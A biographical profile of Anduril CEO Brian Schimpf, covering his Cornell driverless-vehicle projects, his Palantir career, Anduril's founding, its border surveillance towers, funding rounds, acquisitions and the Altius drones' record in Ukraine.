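# Brian Schimpf: from Palantir engineer to co-founder and CEO of Anduril

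## Cornell and Palantir, up to 2017

Brian Schimpf is an American engineer and the chief executive of Anduril Industries, which makes drones, missiles and military software. He co-founded the company in 2017 and has run it ever since, though its best-known founder is Palmer Luckey, the creator of the Oculus headset, according to Allie Garfinkle's Fortune profile *Inside Anduril* (2026). Before Anduril, Schimpf was director of engineering at Palantir Technologies, which sells data software to governments and companies. As a student at Cornell University, he led software teams for two self-driving vehicles. He has also advised several companies that sell technology to governments and served on federal advisory councils, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography *Brian Schimpf*.

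### Weapons contracts and start-up money

The Pentagon buys most of its large weapons from prime contractors. These are big, established companies such as Lockheed Martin or RTX that hold contracts directly with the government and pass parts of the work to subcontractors. When nobody has built the weapon before, the contract is often cost-plus, meaning the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays a fee on top. For example, the two sides might expect a development job to cost $100 million and agree on a fee of $8 million. If the job costs $130 million and the government keeps funding it, the government pays $138 million. With a fixed price of $108 million, the contractor would have lost $22 million.

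Cost-plus contracts let companies take on work with unpredictable costs but give them little reason to keep those costs down. In an interview with Colossus, a podcast publisher, Schimpf discussed how Anduril's business differs from this model. Anduril pays to design its own products and then offers them for sale, so it spends a great deal before the first customer pays anything.

Young companies usually raise such money in funding rounds, which are sales of new shares to investors. The rounds are named in order, starting with seed, Series A and Series B. The share price in a round implies a value for the whole company, and the post-money valuation is that value including the new money. If investors pay $20 million for a fifth of a company, its post-money valuation is $100 million, and it was worth $80 million just before they paid. The $100 million is calculated from the price of that fifth,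 and nobody has offered to buy the whole company for that amount.

### Two driverless vehicles at Cornell

Schimpf earned a Bachelor of Science in operations research and industrial engineering. Operations research is the mathematics of choosing well under constraints, for example in routing and scheduling. He was in the class of 2006, and most records of his student years concern two driverless-vehicle races held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

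Schimpf was one of several students who ran Cornell's autonomous vehicle programme. The biographies that accompany his talks call him its "Founder and Lead", and he may well have helped to start it in 2004, but reports from the time give him narrower titles. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Robotics Team Drives for the Gold* (2005) lists him as head of the computer science sub-team, alongside the heads of three others, including Matt Grimm, who ran the business side and later co-founded Anduril with him. The same newspaper's *C.U. Finalist for DARPA* (2006) reports that in October 2006, when the team was preparing for the second race, Schimpf was leading its artificial intelligence group and another student, Pete Moran, was project manager.

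The 2005 Grand Challenge was a race of about 132 miles across the Mojave desert for a prize of $2 million. Cornell entered a Spider, a military off-road vehicle that Singapore Technologies Kinetics had donated. Schimpf is the fifth of seven authors on the team's paper, *Cornell university's 2005 DARPA grand challenge entry* (Miller, Lupashin and colleagues, 2006).

The Spider tracked its position with a GPS receiver, which updated ten times a second, and an inertial unit, which measured its accelerations and rotations 400 times a second. Software combined the two, and a speed sensor helped when the GPS signal dropped out. Three lidars scanned the ground ahead, measuring distance by timing reflected laser light. Two pointed straight ahead, and the third turned with the vehicle to look around bends. Tom's Hardware's *DARPA Grand Challenge update #3* described this third lidar's turning as the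 secret of the Spider's good performance in the qualifying rounds. The software divided the terrain into squares 40 centimetres across and estimated each square's height and the uncertainty of that estimate. It gave a high penalty to squares that were steep or whose height was uncertain.

Choosing a path over this map was harder than it sounds. In March 2005 Schimpf told The Cornell Daily Sun that the team was considering D*, an algorithm that finds the cheapest route across a grid. Its drawback was that it sometimes produced routes no real vehicle could steer. The planner that the team eventually raced with avoided the problem by starting from drivable shapes. In each cycle it drew 60 smooth curves ahead of the Spider, tried each at four speeds, and discarded those that crossed impassable ground or risked a skid. A curve passed the skid test only if

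$$R > \frac{v^2}{\mu g}$$

where *R* is the radius of its tightest bend, *v* the speed, *g* the acceleration of gravity and *μ* the friction between tyres and ground. The team set *μ* at a cautious 0.15, which at 20 miles an hour rules out any bend with a radius under about 54 metres. Of the curves that were left, the planner took the one with the lowest combination of terrain cost and steering effort. The whole calculation took less than 40 milliseconds. How much of it was Schimpf's own work is hard to tell: Tom's Hardware credited the path-finding code to Isaac Miller, a graduate student on the team.

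Nearly 200 teams entered and 23 reached the final on October 8, 2005. The Spider drove nine miles and hit a concrete wall on an overpass. A few days later, in The Cornell Daily Sun's *C.U. Competes in DARPA Challenge* (2005), team member Aaron Nathan put part of the blame on DARPA's "trigger happy" chase car, whose crew could stop the Spider by radio. In a later analysis, the team put more of the blame on its own software. This account is more convincing because it rests on the vehicle's logs. Errors in the estimate of the Spider's pitch, the angle of its nose, had most likely made flat road look like an obstacle, and the planner steered away from it and into the wall. Schimpf had said in March that the finished software should be able to back up after hitting a rock, but the team ran out of time to add reverse driving, so the Spider could not get free. Five other vehicles completed the course,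 and Stanford's was the fastest.

DARPA moved the next race, the Urban Challenge, to city streets and gave Cornell up to $1 million to prepare. Schimpf told The Cornell Daily Sun that money had driven many of the team's decisions the first time. He put off his graduation to take part, according to a university news release, *CU Team to Build a Self-Driving Car for City Streets* (2006). In the release, he also said that Cornell's 2005 entry had been "technically one of the best vehicles there".

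The new vehicle was a converted Chevrolet Tahoe called Skynet, after the artificial intelligence in the *Terminator* films. *Team Cornell's Skynet* (Miller, Campbell and colleagues, 2009), the main paper on the car, lists Schimpf eighth of thirteen authors. He is not an author of *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), which engineers from both universities wrote together about the car's best-known mishap. That paper also describes how the car worked.

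Skynet detected its surroundings with seven laser scanners, eight radars and several cameras. Combining their readings was difficult because the software had to work out whether a laser and a radar signal from roughly the same place came from one car or two. It kept many alternative guesses about which reading came from which obstacle, and for each guess it estimated where the obstacles were and how fast they were moving. Anduril's Lattice software also merges data from many sensors into one picture.

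The planner had three layers. The top layer worked out the fastest route and picked one of four modes (road, intersection, open zone or blockage). The middle layer handled manoeuvres within that mode, such as changing lanes or waiting for a turn at an intersection. The bottom layer turned the result into a smooth path the car could physically drive, and recalculated it ten times a second.

Eleven driverless cars started on November 3, 2007, on the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California, among ordinary cars with human drivers. About four and a half hours in, Cornell's Skynet came to a tight turn with concrete barriers close on its right. Its software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong obstacle, which put a phantom object on its map for about two seconds. That was long enough for the planner to switch to blockage mode and reverse the car by one length. MIT's Land Rover,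 Talos, was coming up behind. A bug had made the lane three metres too wide on its map, so it pulled out to the left instead of queuing.

Neither program then handled the other car properly. Talos's software treated anything slower than three metres a second as a fixed object, because a lower threshold made too many stationary objects register as moving. Skynet was creeping forward at about half that speed. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane as drawn on Skynet's map, and Skynet's side-facing lasers were bad at locating a car alongside. Fletcher and colleagues reconstructed from the logs that the forward lasers detected Talos only one second before the collision. The cars touched at low speed, suffered minor scrapes and both finished. Virginia Tech (2007) reported that only six of the eleven did so. Cornell finished outside the top three.

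### Palantir

Garfinkle writes that Schimpf went to Palantir straight from Cornell and spent a decade there. *TECHNOLOGY*, a short profile in the Orange County Business Journal, gives nine and a half years, and Mitchell's *Brian Schimpf*, an entry on the news site DefenseScoop, gives "nearly a decade". Nine and a half years fits the other dates best. Anduril launched in June 2017, and nine and a half years before that is December 2007, a month after the Urban Challenge. A full ten years would put him at Palantir before the race. That is possible, since Skynet's team included alumni and part-time helpers, but "a decade" is probably a round number.

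Palantir sells software that brings an organisation's scattered data together so that people can search and analyse it. Its two main platforms in those years were Gotham, for defence and intelligence work, and Foundry, which companies also use. Forward deployed engineers, who work on site with a customer and adapt the software to its problems, did much of the work. Shyam Sankar, now Palantir's chief technology officer, joined in 2006 as its thirteenth employee and created this way of working, according to an author's note at the bookseller Hugendubel.

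*Reflections on Palantir*, an essay by an engineer who spent eight years at the company, describes how its engineers worked. Forward deployed engineers spent three or four days a week at the customer's offices, writing quick, often messy code to solve the customer's problems. Product engineers then rebuilt the useful parts to work for other customers. The essay gives the example of a year at an Airbus factory in Toulouse, where engineers brought data on work orders, missing parts and quality faults into one program to speed up production of the A350 airliner.

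In that account, data integration, the core of this work, takes three steps: getting access to the data, cleaning it, and putting it where everyone who needs it can reach it. In an invented government example, the police hold a warrant for Jon Petersen, born 4 March 1981, that lists a mobile number. The border agency has an entry for "PETERSEN, JONATHAN", born "03/04/81", with the plate of a hire car and the same mobile number, including its country code. A road authority stores plates and the times they passed its toll cameras, but no names.

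A search for "Jon Petersen" would not connect the three records. The engineers first have to persuade each agency to share its data, then convert the dates and phone numbers to a single format. The birth dates and phone numbers in the first two records then match, so the software can suggest that both describe one man. The license plate links him to the toll camera data, and an investigator sees on one screen that the wanted man entered the country last week and drove north yesterday. The match could still be wrong, for example because two relatives share a phone, so the system has to keep the original records for someone to check. It also needs rules about who may see which records, and a log of who viewed them.

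The first step, getting hold of the data, is often the slowest. *Reflections on Palantir* says that some customers bought trials of eight to twelve weeks, and the engineers spent nearly all of that time on this step. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar and Head of Global Commercial*, Sankar agreed with his interviewer that analysis had been the original goal but that the data integration tools turned out to be worth more.

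Schimpf's rise through Palantir is thinly documented. He was an early hire and worked for intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies, according to his Milken Institute biography. The website ICT Mirror says he was a forward deployed engineer for six years, but gives no source. He ended as director of engineering, running the engineering and product organisations. The title carried some weight because by the mid-2010s only five or six people at Palantir were directors, while nearly everyone else was formally a forward deployed engineer. Garfinkle writes that Schimpf still cannot discuss some of what his teams built.

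The biggest claim in the Milken biography is that Schimpf "built the Foundry product". Another version of his biography, The Org's *Brian Schimpf*, says only that he led a large organisation that developed and deployed "data integration and analysis products", and doesn't mention Foundry. Garfinkle's long profile doesn't credit him with building it either. *Reflections on Palantir* doesn't attribute Foundry to a single builder. It describes Foundry as growing out of separate tools for importing data, making charts and building simple web applications, which product engineers wrote to spare their colleagues on site some drudgery. Palantir released Foundry in 2016, around the time Schimpf was running engineering, so he very likely had a large hand in it as a manager. The only source for the claim that he built it, in the ordinary sense of the word, is the biography he supplied.

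Sankar told Garfinkle that Schimpf could take a correct insight, however badly formed, and "turn it into something that could be systematically executed". That description fits a manager better than a lone inventor. It is a former colleague's praise in a magazine profile, but it describes a specific skill.

Separately from Schimpf's work, Palantir sued the US Army over its plans for a new version of its intelligence analysis system. The Army had invited bids only for developing one, but Palantir already sold software that it believed would do the job. In October 2016 the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had broken a 1994 law that requires agencies to find out whether a commercial product can meet their needs before they pay to develop a new one. The court blocked the contract until the Army had done so, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. The ruling did not force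 the Army to buy from Palantir, but it gave companies with finished products firmer grounds to challenge an agency that refused to consider those products. Anduril, which launched in June 2017 with Schimpf as chief executive, meant to be such a company.

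## The founding of Anduril and its first product, 2017 to 2018

The idea for Anduril goes back to June 2014, when Palmer Luckey and Trae Stephens met on Sonora Island in British Columbia, at a retreat hosted by Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Luckey had just sold Oculus to Facebook for $2.3 billion. Stephens had joined Founders Fund six months earlier to look for the next Palantir or SpaceX, according to Harrison and Maini's *Anduril Industries* (2026), a report from the venture firm Contrary. After two years of searching, he had found no defence start-up he wanted to back. He concluded that the United States needed a new prime contractor and that he would have to help start it.

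Accounts differ on when the talk became a plan. Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal* dates the decisive phone call from Luckey to late 2016. Harrison and Maini also date it to 2016, on the first day after Facebook fired Luckey, but he did not leave Facebook until March 2017. Luckey says the company fired him for supporting Donald Trump, which Facebook denies. The two men probably spoke several times during those months. They incorporated Anduril on April 20, 2017, and named it after a sword in *The Lord of the Rings*. On June 4, the New York Times reported that Luckey was working on surveillance technology for borders and military bases, according to IBTimes UK's *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey working on defence startup*.

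### Five founders and a chief executive

Luckey knew how to build new hardware from cheap consumer parts and had money from the Oculus sale. Stephens had studied Arabic and computational linguistics, worked in intelligence and joined Palantir early. Trump had also picked him to help with the Defense Department transition, Gizmodo Australia reported, so he knew officials as well as investors. He became Anduril's executive chairman and stayed on as a partner at Founders Fund.

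Stephens recruited Matt Grimm, a former Palantir colleague whom he considered "the best person I know at starting a company". Grimm, who had been Schimpf's teammate at Cornell, became chief operating officer. Luckey brought in Joe Chen, an Oculus engineer who had been a paratrooper in the Army National Guard and was the only founder who had served in the military. Schimpf, who was then running engineering at Palantir, joined last.

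Accounts differ on how Schimpf joined. Wired reported in June 2018 that Luckey, Stephens and Grimm pitched the company to Palantir's directors (a senior job title there, not the board). Schimpf, one of those directors, decided to join and became chief executive. Harrison and Maini write that the other four founders pitched about half a dozen people, including Schimpf, over a Chick-fil-A lunch at Luckey's house a week after Luckey left Facebook. Everyone at the lunch ended up joining.

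The co-founders told Garfinkle that they had wanted Schimpf in charge from early on. "There were no other candidates," Luckey said. Grimm recalled telling Schimpf that he, Luckey and Stephens had all agreed to defer to him: "This is your company." Schimpf did not accept immediately.

These versions can be reconciled. The lunch may well have been the pitch that Wired described, and Schimpf could have been the last to join and also the only person they considered for chief executive. Stephens and Grimm were old friends of his, and he had met Luckey years before at a Founders Fund event. In Lux Capital's *The future of defense manufacturing with Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf*, an interview by one of Anduril's investors, he said the group "had been talking for years" about a new defence company. It is harder to check how early the others settled on him, because they gave Garfinkle their account nine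 years later, long after he had proved himself in the job. She notes that Schimpf is the only founder who does not insist on that account.

Stephens chose Schimpf as CEO over Luckey, the famous founder, because "engineers want to work for brilliant engineers". Schimpf had also managed large teams that built software for government agencies. Luckey became the public face of the company. The two now share much of its lobbying in Washington, with Schimpf, a Democrat, generally talking to Democrats and Luckey to Republicans.

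Schimpf told Garfinkle that he accepted partly because of a problem he had worked on since his early days at Palantir. The Defense Department keeps its data in many separate systems and struggles to connect them and build new applications on top of them. By 2017 he had begun to understand "what needs to be done and how it needs to be built".

### The Sentry tower

The founders' 2017 pitch to investors included a surveillance tower, described as "perimeter security on a pole". Stephens wanted it for military bases, while Luckey thought it could also guard the border. The pitch also included a headset that would display a map of the battlefield, Luckey told Fortune (2024).

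In June 2017 Anduril contacted a California office of the Department of Homeland Security, which put the company in touch with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol. Boeing had won a government contract in 2006 to build a similar system, a chain of sensors and towers called SBInet, but the department cancelled it in 2011 after spending more than $1 billion.

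Schimpf spent months in the California desert with a handful of engineers, working out of a trailer and writing code. They were due to demonstrate the tower to the department in late September. On the morning of the test, Stephens recalled, Schimpf paced with his eyes closed and asked for silence. Garfinkle reports that the demonstration went well and that the towers became Anduril's first sale. The founders gave no measurements in their recollections, so the border trials of 2018 are better evidence of how the tower performed.

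The tower is about 30 feet high and runs on solar power. It carries a radar, cameras and a computer. According to CBP's description, as summarised by Construction Dive, the radar first scans the surroundings for movement. Radar covers a wide area in any light but on its own is poor at telling a person from a cow, so the tower turns a camera towards whatever moved, and software classifies the image as a person, a vehicle or something to ignore. Schimpf's team had trained the early version of the software on public collections of images. If the software finds something of interest, it alerts a Border Patrol agent, who looks at the image and decides what it is and whether it poses a threat. The tower can identify people up to 1.5 miles away and vehicles beyond 2.5 miles, according to Defense Daily.

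The recognition software runs on the tower itself. According to FedScoop's *CBP more than doubling autonomous sentry towers along Southwest border*, the tower switches on its radio only when the software finds something relevant. Sending video all day would use far more power and require someone to watch it.

Thermal cameras that can identify a person at long range are expensive, so Luckey proposed an infrared laser that would light up a distant target as the camera took its picture, like a flash. Anduril found a suitable laser in a cosmetic hair-removal device and bought it in bulk.

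### How Lattice grew out of the tower

With more than one tower, the software has to match sightings from different towers as well as recognise what is in a picture. Suppose one tower detects a person walking north, who then disappears behind a ridge. Four minutes later, a second tower detects someone 300 metres further on. That is about how far a person walks in four minutes, so the software can treat both sightings as the same person and show the agent one moving dot instead of two. If the second sighting had been two kilometres away, it would have to be someone else, or the same person in a car. Skynet's software at Cornell had to solve a similar problem.

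Lattice, the software that does this matching, combines readings from cameras, radars and thermal sensors into a three-dimensional model of an area and tracks what moves through it. According to Harrison and Maini, Schimpf divides its work into three parts: interpreting the sensor data, presenting the result so that people can decide what to do, and passing their decisions to machines such as drones. The border tower mostly needed the first two. But once the software could accept data from any sensor, Anduril could connect it to other equipment, including other companies' products.

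Garfinkle describes the tower as the beginning of what became Lattice. FedScoop instead calls Lattice Anduril's first product, which CBP then had fitted to towers. Both descriptions are reasonable because the founders wanted a general software platform from the start, and the tower gave its first version a specific use.

### What the border trials showed

In early 2018, Will Hurd, a Republican congressman from Texas, helped arrange an informal test of three towers on private ranch land near the border. Hurd had introduced a bill in 2017 to pay for border surveillance technology, and Anduril had supplied data and analysis for it. Wired reported in June 2018 that the Texas towers led to 55 arrests and the seizure of 982 pounds (445 kilograms) of marijuana in ten weeks. CBP's official test near San Diego led to ten interceptions in its first 12 days. Quartz repeated the figures for arrests and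 interceptions.

Sources give different dates for the San Diego test. Nextgov's *CBP taps Anduril for virtual border sentinel system* (2020) reports a 2020 statement by CBP that it had tested four towers there in early 2018. An Anduril press release, ASDNews' *Anduril Deploys 300th Autonomous Surveillance Tower (AST)* (2024), mentions five towers and dates the test to 2019. CBP's date must be right for the first test, because Wired had published results from it by June 2018. The press release may refer to a later round of testing.

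Both trials come to roughly 0.8 arrests or interceptions a day. The figures show that the towers could detect real people in rough country and that agents could act on the alerts in time, but not how many people the towers missed. Fifty-five arrests in ten weeks would be an excellent result if 60 people crossed that part of Texas, but if 500 did, the towers helped to catch only about one in nine. The figures also don't show how many alerts were false, how many people agents would have caught anyway, or how many noticed the towers and walked around them. A better test would have switched the alerts on and off in alternate weeks and estimated total crossings by a separate method, such as counting footprints.

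It can be hard even to establish that a tower contributed to an arrest. Border Patrol agents record an "assist" when a piece of technology helps them catch someone. *Southwest Border Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that stations in the Rio Grande Valley had credited about 500 assists in seven months to a type of fixed tower that did not exist in their sector. Those records predate Anduril's trials and concern another company's towers, but the Border Patrol was only beginning to fix its record-keeping when Anduril's first results came in. It issued new rules in February 2018.

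### The dispute over border surveillance

Civil liberties groups object to the towers' effect on people who live nearby. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in EFF (2026) that the government's border towers are "indiscriminately trained on towns, school playgrounds, backyards, and vehicles". The American Civil Liberties Union and immigration activists add that surveillance pushes migrants onto more dangerous routes.

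Some of these objections concern towers that Anduril did not make. EFF's example of cameras that can see into homes in residential parts of Arizona involves an older remote video system. But the dispute also involves Anduril's own towers. In April 2026 the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) recorded that CBP had asked the city of San Clemente, California, for permission to put an Anduril tower on a ridge 1.5 miles inland, overlooking most of the city. CBP said it would use the tower to watch for activity at sea.

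According to a 2026 GAO assessment, CBP had 830 towers of all types and planned to have about 2,300 by 2034, all with autonomous functions. Anduril supplies the current autonomous towers, but three companies will compete for future orders.

Anduril responds that its towers track objects and activity and do not identify individuals. Matt Steckman, then its chief revenue officer, told FedScoop in 2020 that people could easily confuse the towers with facial recognition. "This is not that tech; it's wide-area coverage," he said. That July, Luckey argued more broadly that reasonable people of any party could agree that "we need to know what happens on our borders", the Orange County Business Journal reported.

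Steckman's distinction matters because a system that recognised faces could record named people's movements. But it answers only part of the complaint, since an agent who watches someone walk from a particular house to a particular car may be able to identify them without facial recognition. Luckey's argument is about whether to monitor the border at all, and many people who accept it would still object to a camera above their town. Limits on where the cameras may point and how long CBP may keep the images would address that objection more directly, and those decisions are more the agency's than Anduril's.

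### Building first and selling later

Anduril picks a problem, spends its own money building a product to solve it, and then looks for a buyer, rather than waiting for an agency to place an order. "We don't make any money until it actually works," Schimpf told Lux Capital.

This changes who pays for mistakes. Suppose a drone should cost $100 million to develop but ends up costing $150 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $8 million, the government would pay $158 million if it kept funding the work.

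Now suppose a company develops the same drone with $100 million of its own money and earns $0.4 million on each one after the cost of building it. It has to sell 250 drones to break even. If development costs $150 million, it has to sell 375. With an order for 300, the company would have made $20 million on the original budget, but after the overrun it loses $30 million, while the government still pays the same price per drone.

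The company therefore has a strong reason to work quickly and cheaply, and to choose products that customers will buy in large numbers. The model suits surveillance towers and small drones better than it suits aircraft carriers. Schimpf has said that Anduril looks for products it can make cheaper, smarter and in greater quantity, and that it will not build crewed fighters or tanks.

The company also has to persuade an agency to find money for something it never ordered. Harrison and Maini say Anduril hired lobbyists in its first week because the founders had lost time at Palantir on failed attempts to sell to the government. Schimpf has said the company is responsible for helping to think through policy changes as well as for building the technology.

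Anduril needed money before it had anything to sell, and many investors were doubtful. Schimpf recalled that venture capitalists expected a start-up to concentrate on one product and found his plan for a broad range strange. Founders Fund backed the seed round in 2017. Another venture firm says in General Catalyst's *GC Spotlight* that it also invested, when most of its peers considered defence slow and dominated by established companies.

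Dealroom's company profile, *Anduril*, lists a $17 million seed round followed by a $41 million Series A. These figures are consistent with *Secretive Defense Tech Startup Anduril Reaches Unicorn Status* (Marinova, 2019), which reported that Anduril had raised about $58.5 million in total before its next round in September 2019. Dealroom estimates that the company's revenue was $4 million in 2018, the year of the border trials.

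## From border towers to weapons, 2019 to mid-2024

Until 2019 Anduril sold surveillance systems for the border and for military bases. In October of that year it announced its first weapon, a small drone that destroys other drones by ramming them. The company had raised $120 million over the summer at a valuation of about $1 billion, according to Marinova's *Secretive Defense Tech Startup Anduril Is Building Weapons* (2019). Over the next four years Schimpf used larger and larger funding rounds to add attack drones, underwater vehicles, rocket motors and an uncrewed jet. Most of these came from companies that Anduril bought.

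### The Anvil interceptor

Anduril's engineers came up with the ramming drone, now called Anvil, over a weekend. They built a working prototype and sent the Pentagon a video of it. The US military then ordered a few for testing. By the end of 2019, Anduril had delivered some to American and British forces and had a contract to send them to combat zones overseas.

Anvil is a four-rotor drone that works with the surveillance equipment Anduril already sold. Radars and cameras feed Lattice, which tracks an approaching drone. Once Anvil is in the air, its own camera and recognition software find the target, and the operator can order it to ram. It reportedly reaches 200 miles an hour. At that speed a five-kilogram object carries about 20 kilojoules of energy, as much as a small car at 13 miles an hour, so it can wreck a light drone without explosives. In October 2023 Anduril added Anvil-M, which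 carries an explosive, for targets weighing up to about 25 kilograms. An Anvil test in August 2025 started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

Schimpf explained the demand for such systems in *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), an interview by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Anduril's investors. He said a base under drone attack may have only minutes to respond, and often needs one person to watch the radar, another to watch the camera and a third to fire the weapon, who lose time talking to each other. Software that combines the sensor data can show one person which objects are threats and suggest how to stop them.

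Anduril later built a bigger interceptor, Roadrunner, also with its own money. It has jet engines, takes off vertically and can circle while an operator decides whether to attack. If the operator decides not to, Roadrunner lands and can fly again. Schimpf told Lux Capital in November 2024 that Anduril had started with little more than one buyer's promise to take the first 50. By then, he said, US forces had Roadrunner throughout the Middle East.

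### Four funding rounds

Anduril's $41 million Series A had come before the border trials made its name. The next four rounds brought in about $2.25 billion.

| Round | Date | Raised | Valuation | Main investors | Steps before the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series B | September 2019 | $120 million | Over $1 billion | Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Andreessen Horowitz | First Anvil deliveries |
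| Series C | July 2020 | $200 million | About $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund | Larger border contracts, purchase of Area-I |
| Series D | June 2021 | $450 million | $4.6 billion | Elad Gil (lead) | Purchases of Copious Imaging and Dive Technologies |
| Series E | December 2022 | $1.48 billion | $8.48 billion | Valor Equity Partners (lead) | Purchases of Adranos and Blue Force Technologies |

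The last column gives the order of events, but it doesn't prove that a particular round paid for a particular purchase, since a company pools its money. Anduril raised the 2020 money for US military projects. It said the 2022 money would pay for research and development and for expanding the products it already sold to the United States and its allies.

Investors valued Anduril at about $2 billion in July 2020, when it had received only about $28 million from unclassified contracts. That month Customs and Border Protection signed a five-year, $25 million contract for towers, and in September it added $36 million. Schimpf told Lux Capital that Anduril had its first "quarter billion dollar program of record", meaning a programme with its own line in the government's budget, about two years after it started. The two border contracts totalled $61 million, and the company was three years old by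 then, so he was probably counting everything the agency planned to spend on towers over many years.

If the valuations include the new money, the four groups of investors bought roughly 12, 10, 10 and 17 per cent of the company. Someone who owned 10 per cent just before the 2019 round and bought no more shares would have held about 5.9 per cent after the 2022 round. At the 2022 share price, that smaller stake was worth about $500 million, compared with $88 million at the start. (This ignores shares issued to employees, which would reduce the stake further.)

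Series E was more than three times the size of Series D and came ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Investors who had found weapons distasteful in 2017 now wanted a stake in a company that made them. In the Andreessen Horowitz interview, Schimpf called the invasion "probably the single biggest shift I've seen" in how people thought about defence.

### Growth by acquisition

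Schimpf told Lux Capital that Anduril looks for companies whose growth it can speed up by two or three years. Typically the target has a good product, and a government is about to make a decision that will settle a market for a decade. But the target is too small for officials to trust it with a large contract, or it lacks the software, factories or political contacts to win one, so Anduril supplies what is missing.

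In April 2021, Anduril bought Area-I, an Atlanta company founded by aerospace researchers from Georgia Tech. Area-I made Altius, a winged drone that launches from a tube. A transport plane, helicopter, larger drone or ground vehicle can carry the tube. The purchase gave Anduril a drone that had a much longer range than its own small helicopters and could carry a warhead.

Anduril bought Dive Technologies, a Boston maker of autonomous underwater vehicles, in February 2022. Schimpf considers the purchase one of the best examples of his method. Before the deal closed, Anduril proposed to the Royal Australian Navy that they jointly build an uncrewed submarine the size of a school bus. Four months later, he said, they signed a $100 million agreement to develop it. The first hull was in the water about 18 months after the first sketch, while a comparable American programme had taken about ten years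 to reach that point. Australia later signed a production contract worth $1.1 billion. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital, who interviewed Schimpf, recalled that Dive had once asked Lux for money and that he thought it would do better inside Anduril. Lux owns a large stake in Anduril, so Wolfe had an interest in that outcome.

In June 2023 Anduril bought Adranos, which makes solid rocket motors. These motors are casings packed with fuel that burns without outside air, and they power most of the missiles that armies fire in large numbers. Two companies dominated American production, and the war in Ukraine had shown how slowly they could increase output. Anduril could now make motors for its own missiles and for sale to prime contractors.

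Anduril bought Blue Force Technologies, a North Carolina company, in September 2023. The company was developing Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to simulate enemy aircraft in fighter pilot training. Anduril offered Fury to the Air Force for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, and seven months after the purchase the Air Force chose it as one of two designs to develop.

Altius, Fury and the technology behind the Australian submarine all began at companies Anduril bought, which complicates its account of itself as a company that builds products with its own money and then sells them. Government contracts had largely funded Area-I, so taxpayers had already paid for part of the early work on Altius. Schimpf's contribution was to choose companies at the right moment and turn their prototypes into large programmes, which is close to the skill Shyam Sankar said Schimpf had at Palantir.

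### Altius in Ukraine

The armed version of Altius is a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air and then dives onto a target. The Altius-600M can circle for up to four hours before it strikes, according to OODA Loop's *How Silicon Valley’s Oppenheimer found lucrative trade in AI weapons*. This helps against targets that move or hide, such as an air defence radar whose crew may switch it on for only ten minutes at a time. A missile aimed at the radar's last known position may arrive after the crew has driven off, but a drone already circling nearby can attack when the radar comes back on.

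OODA Loop reports that the US government bought hundreds of Altius-600Ms as military aid for Ukraine. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives a smaller figure of about 100 Altius drones, delivered in 2023 under a $40 million contract for operations in the Black Sea. The figures may cover different orders. The contract price is about $400,000 per drone, though it probably included launchers and training.

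Radio jamming was the main danger to these drones apart from gunfire and missiles. A drone usually depends on satellite signals to find its position, and on a radio link to receive commands and send back pictures. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. A jammer closer to the drone than the operator is has an advantage, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels. With equal transmitters and antennas, noise from a jammer four kilometres from the drone is 100 times stronger when it arrives than the signal from an operator 40 kilometres away. Drone makers respond by changing frequencies or by letting the drone navigate without outside signals. Schimpf has said the two sides now change their signals within weeks.

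In July 2024 Michigan Public reported that critics saw many bugs still to fix in the AI weapons sent to Ukraine. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* covered setbacks across Anduril's products. According to *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, from the Ukrainian site Militarnyi, the Journal found that Altius drones used by the SBU, Ukraine's security service, lost communication under Russian jamming and missed their targets, and that the SBU stopped using them in 2024. Dev.ua adds that some crashed.

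Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* focused on other failures. Two Altius drones had crashed that month in US Air Force tests, one after falling 8,000 feet. Reuters also found problems with about 40 Ghosts, the small reconnaissance helicopters that Anduril had sent to Ukraine in 2022. The jamming it described affected the Ghosts, not the Altius drones. DroneXL's *Anduril Altius Drones Crash Twice* (2025) paired Anduril's claim that it had learned from those problems with a January 2025 video of a Ghost spinning out of control.

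Anduril denies that Ukraine has stopped using Altius and says its drones have destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. The denial and the Journal's report could both be true, because the SBU is only one of several Ukrainian services with drones. But dev.ua writes that Ukraine's defence forces as a whole stopped using Altius in 2024, and Garfinkle reports that Ukrainian forces "largely" stopped. The claim about targets is hard to check from outside. The total is possible because a single air defence system can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hits on such systems could account for most of it even if most of the drones missed.

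DroneXL responds to the same claim by citing a Ukrainian official who said that 96 per cent of the country's million drones were made in Ukraine. This shows that Anduril mattered little to the war as a whole, which Reuters says of Western drone makers in general. It doesn't show whether Altius worked, because a hundred drones would be a tiny share of a million even if every one had hit its target.

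Schimpf's first public answer, in December 2025, was combative. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that people in a disrupted industry "get grumpy" and look for ways to knock a newcomer down. He expected the established contractors to "fight dirty". He did not address what former Anduril employees, military officials and people who worked with drones at the front had told Reuters, though the contractors may well have encouraged bad press.

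In May 2026 he told Garfinkle more directly that Altius had not matched Ukraine's needs. Anduril had designed it for launch from aircraft, which suits American forces because they usually fight far from their bases. Ukraine was fighting on its own territory and did better with cheap drones that soldiers could launch from the ground and factories could build in huge numbers. If the war started a year later, he said, Anduril would first send Barracuda, its long-range missile.

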